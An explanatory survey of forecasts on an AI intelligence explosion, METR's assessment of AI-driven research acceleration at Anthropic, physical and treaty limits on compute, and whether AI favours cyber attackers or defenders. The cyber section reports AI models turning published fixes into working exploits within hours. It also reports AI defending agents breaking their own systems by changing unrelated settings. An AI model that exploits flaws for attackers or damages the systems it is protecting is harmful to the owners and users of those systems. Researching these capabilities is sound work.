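Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes a historical argument against the alternative model. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run has fallen over the past ten years. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not. This counts against an elasticity near zero, but not against one of 0.7 or 0.9.

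### How much progress could fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, forecast what would happen once AI can fully automate AI research. They imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, so that research labor rises 900-fold while computing power stays constant. They estimate about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would then happen within one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would.

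A year of progress here means a year's progress at the recent pace, with gains from both computing power and software. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounted for half of that progress, so three years of progress from software alone would require six years' worth of software improvement.

Davidson and Houlden ran their simulation many times, drawing the uncertain parameters from wide ranges. One parameter is how much automation initially speeds up software progress, which ranges from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. Another, r, determines whether progress then keeps accelerating. If r is above 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the one before, and if it is below 1, progress slows down again. Their range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The results also depend on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, which they call a massive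 remaining uncertainty. The evidence for the initial speedup includes a survey of only five researchers, whose estimates of the speedup in overall progress ranged from 2 to 20 times. Davidson and Houlden say they put little faith in the exact numbers.

They also assume that σ equals 1, which skeptics reject. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, argued that labor and capital in American manufacturing have an elasticity of about 0.7, and that a similar value for AI research would stop an explosion before software efficiency had improved tenfold. In the table above, σ = 0.7 limits effective research to five times its starting level. Davidson and Houlden's median speedup of 8 is above that limit, so the two sides disagree about the initial speedup, before AI has improved itself further.

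The note from Forethought argues in response that estimates from manufacturing are a poor guide because they come from cases in which the ratio of labor to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run a growing number of experiments. Finally, by the note's own calculation, the skeptics' elasticity would mean that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only about six times faster.

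That last consequence does seem hard to believe, but the claim that the true ceiling is above ten is based on conversations with AI researchers and lists of things they might do with more labor, not measurement. The note acknowledges that a skeptic could accept a low ceiling. Its best guess corresponds to a σ between 5/6 and 1, where computing power would hardly limit the early stages of an explosion but could well stop the later ones. The note gives a 10 to 40 percent chance of a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) within a year, without more hardware.

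### What METR found at Anthropic

All of these forecasts concern AI that can fully automate research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead examines how much AI was already speeding up research at a leading company. The assessment took eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

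Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said it would not have been surprised if the rate had been 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other choices in the analysis, such as the assumed spread of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these versions fit the data about equally well.

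The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration is not real, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR also notes that a slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it is.

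METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speedup but thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, an analysis for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's estimate to calculate that AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the overall speedup were actually 1.4, the same 80 percent share would reduce AI's contribution to about 1.3.

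Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, saying the information could help other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Anthropic also called off a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. As METR wrote, readers therefore have to trust its judgment more than would be ideal.

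Regulators may miss an acceleration if they see only public releases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the scores of Anthropic's public models are consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Only the scores of unreleased models rule this out. METR, also drawing on private data, judged it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July, something that public releases alone would have given little reason to suspect.

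### Research without a clear measure of success

AI does much worse when it has to do open-ended research on its own. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that many recent evaluations have found agents making progress on research tasks whose success is easy to verify. But in much AI research, researchers often cannot tell right away whether an idea has worked, and they have to test hypotheses, backtrack and try unconventional approaches.

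To test agents on such work, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars in credits and computing power to produce their own papers. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers but quickly dropped them on the basis of poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterward. When AI reviewers pointed out problems, the agents added caveats instead of trying something else. Both agents finished with more than half their budget unspent.

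Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kapoor and his co-author Narayanan also acknowledge that their well-known skepticism about explosive progress could have influenced the study. They recruited collaborators with other views to partly offset this. One reader objected that the software around the model, which manages its time, budget and notes, may have caused some of the failures. If so, better software could fix them without a better model.

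These results are compatible with METR's. METR measured progress at a company where people still choose the research directions, and it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. AI can still help people implement research ideas faster. One Anthropic researcher told METR that each idea used to take a day or two to implement, so people skipped some experiments, and that with AI they now try far more.

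AI also improves fastest on tasks with a clear measure of success. When the goal is to make a program run faster or pass a test, an agent can try thousands of variations and keep the best, and developers can use the same signal to train the next model. Nobody has a comparable signal for whether a research question is worth a month's work. AECI consists of benchmarks, so it reflects the kind of ability developers find easiest to train.

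Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues think that the slow parts of research could limit its overall speed. Suppose AI makes half of the work a hundred times faster and leaves the other half unchanged. Research then takes 50.5 percent of its former time, so it goes slightly less than twice as fast. If AI instead speeds up 90 percent of the work by the same factor, research goes about nine times as fast. The overall speedup therefore depends more on how much of the work remains hard for AI than on how fast AI does the rest.

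In *AI Takeoff*, the LessWrong user ronbodkin (2026) models how much the timing could depend on two kinds of research judgment. The first is the ability to predict whether a result from a small experiment will hold at large scale, which developers can check and train. The second is the ability to tell whether a better score reflects something valuable, which is much harder to check. If both improve equally fast, the model projects that AI will outperform top experts at nearly everything by June 2027. If the second improves one-sixth as fast as the first, the date moves to February 2029. Nobody has measured either rate, but even the later date is little more than two years away.

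### Whether the speedup compounds

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes METR's estimate is correct and works out how much AI must be helping each researcher. Overall progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speedup and how much of it is due to AI are uncertain.

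Better algorithms in turn require both labor and experiments. If the two have equal weight and σ equals 1, the speedup in labor has to be the square of the speedup in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so the current speedup in labor has to be higher, perhaps 10 times. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said that AI made them about 12 times as fast. Brinsa notes that METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, and an employee who works 12 times as fast may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

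Cotra's larger worry is that the speedup will compound as better AI makes researchers even faster. She writes that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. As an invented example, suppose research now runs at twice its old pace, and the pace doubles each time researchers complete what used to be a year of progress. The first such year takes six months, the next takes three, and the one after that takes six weeks. Ten years of progress take just under twelve months. If the pace instead stays at twice the old rate, they take five years. If it keeps doubling until a shortage of computing power caps it at five times the old rate, they take about two years and four months.

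METR's estimate is not enough to distinguish these cases. With equal weights, σ = 0.5 allows effective research to double at most, so that value is too low if AI has made algorithms improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. But σ = 0.7 allows up to a fivefold increase, which is more than enough to explain what METR observed, and that limit would still stop an explosion early.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reaches a similar conclusion, treating the assessment as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he expected but only moderate evidence for an explosion afterward. The acceleration counts against the view that extra labor barely helps without more computing power, but it does not test the view he finds more plausible, that computing power limits progress to several times today's pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses that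 METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks, and a limit that takes effect at five times the old pace might be hard to detect at twice that pace.

Algorithms that help only in very large training runs could also create a bottleneck. If much of recent progress came from such algorithms, progress would slow once training runs stopped growing, however many AI researchers were looking for new ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the effect is probably small, but his argument relies on a guess about how companies measure algorithmic progress. He asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

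The AI Futures Project is less cautious. Before METR's report, even in its most aggressive forecast, the group gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues now all expect an AI to arrive in 2027 that makes human researchers unnecessary, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. These forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, although the group recommends one.

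Part of their argument does not depend on compounding. Even if recent progress only continues at its current rate, they still estimate that AI will probably replace human researchers by the end of 2027. This extrapolation would fail if the acceleration were closer to 1.1 than 1.9, or if AI's research judgment, which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues found lacking, improved more slowly than its benchmark scores.

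Decisions that depend on takeoff speed have different thresholds. Looking inside companies is worthwhile once unreleased models reveal something important that public ones do not, which has already happened at Anthropic. Funding safety research early makes sense if automation is only a year or two away, whether or not an explosion follows. A small lead becomes decisive only if the acceleration compounds long enough for the leader to outpace a rival going through the same process a few months later. That requires a σ close to 1 or above, and the evidence from Anthropic is equally compatible with 0.7.

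## Physical limits on AI progress

Chips are the obvious thing for a government to control if it wants to be able to slow AI down, because only a few factories can make them and large numbers of them use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. If progress soon comes to depend on more chips, more energy and slow experiments in the physical world, a cap on computing power can slow AI effectively, and society has time to adapt. If algorithms can instead improve by many orders of magnitude on existing chips, hardware limits take effect late and a cap is much less effective.

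### Energy per operation

The firmest limit comes from thermodynamics. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least k × T × ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature (300 kelvin) that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule therefore allows at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives this figure.

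Chipmakers count arithmetic operations rather than erased bits. According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt data center filled with its new Rubin chips can perform 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second when training AI with 4-bit numbers. That is 1.4 × 10¹³ operations per joule. The room for improvement is much smaller than the 25-million-fold gap between this figure and the physical limit on bit erasures per joule, because each operation involves many bits.

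*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how many transistor switches each operation takes. A minimal circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, and roughly a tenth of them switch during an operation. Real chips also need control circuits, so the paper uses a range of 30 to 3,000 switches per operation. If every switch erased one bit at Landauer's minimum energy, chips could become 8,000 to 800,000 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's Rubin.

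Ordinary chips will not reach the theoretical minimum energy, because a transistor running at it would make constant errors. Reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times as much energy. Charging the wires between transistors also takes energy, probably more than the switching itself. Accounting for both, Ho and colleagues estimate a limit of about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule for CMOS, the technology behind nearly all of today's processors. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

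The Rubin data center is about 340 times below that limit, but much of its electricity goes to cooling, networking and other equipment. If the chips themselves use 40 percent of the electricity, as Epoch AI's estimates of total power use imply, they are only about 130 times below the limit. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives two slightly different rates of improvement, 40 percent a year and a doubling every 2.7 years (29 percent a year). At those rates, chips would reach the limit in 15 to 23 years. It may take longer, because some past gains came from using less precise numbers, and number formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

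Neither limit is absolute. Landauer's bound applies only to operations that destroy information. Reversible circuits, which would recover most of their energy instead of releasing it as heat, could in principle go below it. Ho and colleagues leave out reversible, optical and analog designs because these would require a very different kind of chip.

Energy costs also limit how far the price of computation can fall. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100, the NVIDIA chip released in 2022, cost about $30,000 and would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years. If such chips became free but no more efficient, computation would still cost about a tenth as much as before.

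### How efficiently a machine could learn

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. If it performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, a common but very rough estimate, it performs 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, less than four times as many as the Rubin data center. The brain's larger advantage may be how little computation it needs to learn.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden compare AI training with human learning to estimate how far software can improve. Thirty years of life is about 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ operations per second, a person becomes an expert with about 10²⁴ operations. They assume that the first AI able to fully automate AI research will take about 10²⁸ operations to train. Matching human learning would therefore make training 10,000 times as efficient. Because both figures are uncertain, they use a range of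 100 to 1,000,000 times.

People are not perfect learners either. Davidson and Houlden list several ways a machine could learn better and guess at the gain from each.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Far more data for a brain of the same size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Study only relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality material | 3 to 300 times |
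| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct exchange of information between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The first row has a wide range because the brain has about 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, assuming one per second. Language models learn most efficiently with about 20 pieces of data per parameter. By that standard, the brain has far too many connections for the data it takes in, although the rule may not apply to brains.

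Multiplying the low guesses gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives about 14. Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

The evidence that AI could match human learning efficiency is stronger than the evidence for the further gains in this estimate. People already learn this efficiently, so it is possible, though the comparison ignores the evolution that shaped the brain before birth. No comparable example shows that the further gains are possible. The largest improvement in the training efficiency of language models that Davidson and Houlden know of is two orders of magnitude over three years.

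### How an explosion runs out

In their simulation, software improves more slowly as it nears the limit. Each doubling of software multiplies the time needed for the next one by

2^(p × (1/r − 1)),

where r is the parameter from the previous section and p describes how much extra labor speeds up research. At p = 0.3, their median, twice as many researchers working in parallel make research 23 percent faster. If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling is quicker than the last. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit.

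Suppose all the parameters have their median values. Software doubled every three months before full automation, which makes progress eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes 11 days. The limit is 44 doublings away and r starts at 1.2. After eight doublings, r has dropped below 1, and research is only about 16 percent faster than at the start. Software doubles 26 times in the first year and five times in the second. After about a year and a half, progress has slowed to its pace before automation, with software still about 15 doublings short of the limit.

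In this case, the distance to the limit makes little difference at first. Software doubles 19 times in the first year if the limit is 24 doublings away, and it doubles 31 times if the limit is 64 doublings away. The distance matters much more when r is high. If r is 3.6, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, software reaches the limit in three or four months at either distance, so the explosion produces 24 or 64 doublings depending on where the limit is.

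The assumption that r falls steadily is a guess. Davidson and Houlden point out that returns could stay high until software is almost at the limit, or collapse much earlier, for example because further gains require huge experiments.

But even the low end of their range would transform AI. They cite an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, of what a million-fold increase in effective compute would do. A company with 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast, would end up with 30 million much more capable ones, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. Whether the limit is 6 or 16 orders of magnitude away therefore hardly matters to a government deciding whether to prepare for superintelligence, though a limit only one order of magnitude away would matter a great deal.

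### Chips and electricity

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly six in 2023. The record for computing power in a single data center doubles every seven months.

AI chip production depends on very few companies. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them, and three companies make most of the fast memory the chips need. Epoch AI thinks memory was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. This concentration makes export controls possible, but smuggling weakens them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power.

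Electricity looks less likely to stop growth. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that AI data centers in the United States could need 100 gigawatts by 2030 if current trends continue. All of American industry used an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025. Ostrovsky expects supply to keep up, because energy costs little compared with chips and companies can build their own gas turbines. The AI company xAI opened a 140-megawatt data center in 122 days. The largest training runs may need more power than any single American plant can generate, but developers could spread them over several sites.

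Construction time is also a constraint. The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years. That delay matters little if software progress takes decades, but in the median case above, software would double 31 times before a new data center opened.

### What more intelligence can achieve

Even if AI becomes far more intelligent than people, the world may not change as quickly as AI improves. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei proposes asking how much more could be achieved with extra intelligence, just as economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker or field. These "marginal returns" to intelligence are high when a task is held back by a lack of good thinking and low when it is held back by something else, such as missing data, slow experiments, human institutions or the laws of physics.

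AI could speed up medicine even if each clinical trial took as long as before. No amount of intelligence can reveal in a week whether a new drug prevents relapses over five years. But if AI chose better drugs to test, so that one in two succeeded instead of one in ten, the same number of trials would yield five times as many treatments. Amodei adds that trials are often slow because the drugs barely work, and that regulators approved the COVID vaccines within a year. He forecasts that biology will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, roughly ten times the usual pace.

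Narayanan and Kapoor expect the obstacles to last longer. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe a long causal chain between more capable AI and its effects on society. AI causes benefits and harms when people deploy it, so companies, regulators and professions have many chances to shape the outcome. They think this would stay true even if AI learned to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power "are (and should be) external to those systems".

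Limits on what AI is allowed to do are partly choices. A hospital can refuse to let an AI prescribe drugs without a doctor's approval, but only as long as the hospital, its competitors and its regulators want to keep that rule. Someone who expects strong competition between companies or countries will be less confident that such limits will last.

*The industrial explosion*, by researchers at Forethought, argues that AI could also remove many of the material obstacles, in three stages. In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Forethought roughly estimates that this would increase output about tenfold within a few years, with a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run organizations and another doubling from more people doing manual work. In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and a fully automated economy can copy itself about once a year. In the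 third, tiny machines build things almost atom by atom.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also estimates about a year for the second stage. Binder uses American input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others, to calculate how long an economy would need to reproduce itself if labor were free. The method has the advantage of relying on existing technology, but it assumes full automation, which Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute.

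According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, robot production doubles about every three years on average. A shortage of high-precision gears currently limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output. Reaching a billion robots a year from current output would take about 16 years if production doubled every year, and 48 if it doubled every three years. The early years of an industrial explosion would therefore depend heavily on human workers and their willingness to take part.

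In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for doubling every week. Such growth would run into shortages of energy or materials within months, because a year of it would multiply the starting stock by more than four quadrillion.

### What a cap on hardware would still restrain

Only some of these limits are laws of nature, and AI is still far from reaching most of those. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 need about 30 gigawatts, and the Earth receives nearly six million times that much power from the sun. Money and time can remove shortages of memory, gears and grid connections. A planner choosing a policy for the next five years can ignore Landauer's bound, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, but needs to account for delays such as a two-year wait for a new factory.

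A treaty's effect depends greatly on which quantity it caps. The table shows how much computing power could grow under different caps if the trends above continued and developers replaced old chips with new ones.

| What the treaty caps | Yearly growth in computing power | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 times | 9,500 times |
| Number of chips | 1.6 times | 110 times |
| Electricity | 1.3 to 1.4 times | 13 to 29 times |
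| Total computing power | none | none |

Algorithms can still improve under even the strictest of these caps. Suppose a treaty limits training runs to a hundredth of the computation that a dangerous model would need with today's algorithms. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability halves about every six months. At that pace, the cap would delay the dangerous model by 3.3 years. If AI made software progress eight times as fast, the delay would shrink to five months. Smuggling matters less. If smuggled chips made up a third of a country's computing power, as in China, they would shorten the 3.3-year delay by about three and a half months.

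The cap would last longer if a lack of computing power also slowed research on algorithms. Whether it would depends on how well labor can replace experiments. The cap would last indefinitely only if the margin it leaves were larger than all the efficiency algorithms could still gain, which in this case means they could never become a hundred times as efficient.

The relevant gain here is a reduction in the computation needed to produce a dangerous model, not an increase in how capable a model can become with a fixed amount. Davidson and Houlden think there is much less room for such reductions than for increases in capability, since nobody could train a human-level AI with the computation a chatbot uses for one word. Human learning suggests that large reductions are still possible. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train its 2025 model Grok 4, 500 times as many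 as a person's brain is thought to perform in its first 30 years. A single rack of 72 Rubin chips running at full speed could perform those 30 years' worth of operations in less than five days. If algorithms ever learned as efficiently as people do, inspectors would have to find individual racks rather than data centers the size of a power plant.

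## Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

A limit on computing power can delay a dangerous model, but whoever eventually builds one still has to decide who else may use it. A developer whose new model is very good at finding software flaws can release it to everyone, offer it first to vetted defenders (such as the companies that make browsers and operating systems), or keep it from all outsiders. The best choice depends largely on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the model, known as the offense-defense balance.

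Most of the evidence comes from cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders both look for flaws that let an outsider read a program's data or take control of the program. Defenders fix these flaws with small changes called patches.

### Why the balance can reverse

Whether a technology favors attackers or defenders may depend on how much both sides invest. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) model conflict with a contest success function, which gives the attacker's chance of success for each combination of attacking and defending effort. In their simple models of cyberattacks and ground invasions, growth in investment by both sides favors the attacker when investment is low and the defender once it is high enough. They suggest that this pattern could help explain the effects of AI wherever it mainly scales up what people can already do.

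A small invented model shows how this can happen. A program has 100 flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability a, and the defender finds and fixes each one with probability d, independently of the attacker. A flaw is usable if the attacker finds it and the defender has missed it, which happens with probability a(1 − d). The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is therefore

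1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^100.

The table assumes that both sides have equally good tools, so that a equals d.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance of at least one usable flaw | The same, if users never install a tenth of the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 63% | 63% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 10% | over 99.9% |

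Suppose a system has 100 flaws. If both sides find 1 percent of them, the attacker finds one on average, and the defender has almost certainly missed it. At 10 percent, the attacker finds ten, and the defender has fixed about one of those. Up to 10 percent, then, equal progress helps only the attacker. At 99 percent, the attacker finds nearly every flaw, but the defender has left only one unfixed on average. At 99.9 percent, the defender has usually left none.

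Defenders gain almost nothing from most of the improvement. Even when both sides reach 95 percent, the attacker still has a usable flaw 99 times in 100. A government that watched AI raise both sides from 50 to 95 percent could conclude that defensive AI was useless, just before it began to help.

The model leaves out two things that help defenders. One is that real attacks often need more than one flaw, because well-built software has several layers of protection. If an attacker has to get through two independent layers with 100 flaws each, and the defender has a 99 percent chance of fixing each flaw, the attacker's chance of success drops from 63 to 40 percent. If the defender's chance is 99.9 percent, the attacker's drops below 1 percent.

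If both sides use the same AI, their searches also aren't independent. In the extreme case, the attacker finds only flaws that the defender has found too, so a defender who searches first can fix them all before the attacker uses them, even if the AI is mediocre. This is the main argument for giving defenders a new model before anyone else. A defender whose model is older than the attacker's is much worse off. If the attacker finds 99 percent of the flaws and the defender finds 90 percent, the attacker is practically certain to have one that the defender missed.

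### Finding flaws and repairing them

A fix protects a computer only after someone installs it. The last column of the table changes only one assumption, by supposing that a computer is missing a random tenth of the fixes. The attacker's chance of success then goes back to almost 100 percent, however good the defender's tools are. Even if both sides find every flaw, missing 1 percent of the fixes gives the attacker a 63 percent chance, and missing 0.1 percent gives about 10 percent. Once AI is good at finding flaws, the outcome depends mainly on how quickly and completely fixes reach users.

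The distribution of missing fixes also matters. If nine computers in ten have every fix and the rest have none, most users are safe, and the damage depends on who owns the unpatched ones. Medical devices and industrial control systems are among the hardest to update, because many can go offline only at fixed times.

Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Suppose a software maker publishes 100 fixes a year, users receive each one 19 days later, and attackers need 30 days to exploit a flaw once its fix is published. The attackers are always too late. If AI cuts their time to one day, each flaw is open to attack for 18 days, and the chance that at least one is open on any given day is 99 percent. Delivering fixes within a week lowers this only to 81 percent. To lower it to 10 percent, each flaw could be open for no more than about nine hours. In this example, the advantage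 switches from defenders to attackers when exploiting a flaw starts to take less time than delivering its fix.

AI has already greatly shortened the time attackers need to exploit a published flaw. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 published flaws took a month or more to exploit. In the paper's own tests, Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability, exploited some recently fixed flaws in Firefox and Windows within hours. For the Firefox flaws, the fix was public for a median of 19 days before the release that contained it. Windows fixes typically take seven days to reach 90 percent of the devices in a well-managed fleet.

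These were laboratory tests by the company that makes the model. The Firefox tests covered one component outside the full browser, and a real attacker would also have to find targets and avoid detection. But *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) later reported a similar result against the whole browser, using GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model broke into all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. Computing costs were about $1,000 per version, after the team had spent more than $100,000 on preparation and trials. The team spent a similar sum on Chrome and achieved nothing. Ament and colleagues say they make no claim about the overall balance between offense and defense.

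Firefox is also the best-documented case of AI helping defenders. Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. After gaining access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

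A count of fixes isn't enough to calculate d, because nobody knows how many flaws remain. The later attacks on the most recent Firefox versions relied partly on an unpublished flaw, so exploitable flaws remained even after 423 fixes in a month. The share of flaws known to attackers that defenders had already fixed would be more informative, but attackers don't publish lists of the flaws they know about.

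Finding flaws faster can make security worse for a while. If each fix waits 19 days for a release, 30 fixes a month leave about 19 waiting at any time, and 423 a month leave about 268. Most of the flaws could never support a serious attack, but every fix is public while it waits. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week for this reason. The blog post *a year to fix security* says that, across the industry, AI can now find and repair flaws faster than people can, and that "the hard remaining part is deploying the fixes."

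### What experts expect

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected nine arguments from the literature for an offensive advantage and nine for a defensive one. He added 48 claims about the character of cyber conflict and asked how AI at various levels of ability would change each of them. He listed 44 expected effects, some of which favor attackers and some defenders.

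Lohn concludes that there is no single answer, partly because people define the balance between attackers and defenders differently. It can refer to what each side spends, how much damage attacks do, how easily a weak country can threaten a strong one, or how much inconvenience security imposes on everyone. He calls the individual assessments preliminary. Without knowing the sizes of the 44 effects, a developer can't add them up to decide whether to release a model, but the list does show where policy could shift the balance. In its summary of the work, CSET says that defenders could gain more from AI than attackers if AI does defensive work reliably and if defenders keep up with the faster discovery of flaws, which again depends on repairing them quickly enough.

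*Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by a National Academies panel of experts, predicts that AI will favor attackers in the near term because it speeds up attackers' work more than defenders'. One AI can quickly find a flaw or write a deceptive message, while defenders have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and install patches without breaking the systems people depend on. In the longer term, the panel thinks defenders could gain a lasting advantage, because they can see their own networks from the inside and could have AI test and repair them continuously.

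The forecast fits the flaw model, in which equal progress first helps attackers and later defenders, but it is a judgment. The National Academies prepared the document as a rapid consultation without formal findings or recommendations, and the panel says there is no widely accepted way to measure AI's offensive or defensive ability. The panel also doesn't say when the advantage would shift to defenders, and a developer deciding this year would need to know whether the near term lasts two years or ten.

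### A contest between AI agents

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tried to measure directly whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. They ran 23 matches on a platform for hacking competitions. In each match, two teams received identical computers with built-in flaws and had 15 minutes to defend their own and break into the other's. Each team had one AI agent for attack and one for defense, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.

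Of the 46 defending agents, 25 (54.3 percent) repaired at least one flaw, while 13 of the 46 attacking agents (28.3 percent) gained access to the opposing computer. If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would arise about 2 percent of the time.

The defenders' advantage disappeared when Balassone and colleagues made the definition of successful defense more realistic. Only 23.9 percent of the defenders repaired a flaw and kept their services fully available throughout. Several damaged their own systems by changing settings that had nothing to do with the flaw. 15.2 percent met both conditions and also kept the attacker out. Neither figure differs significantly from the attackers' success rate of 28.3 percent.

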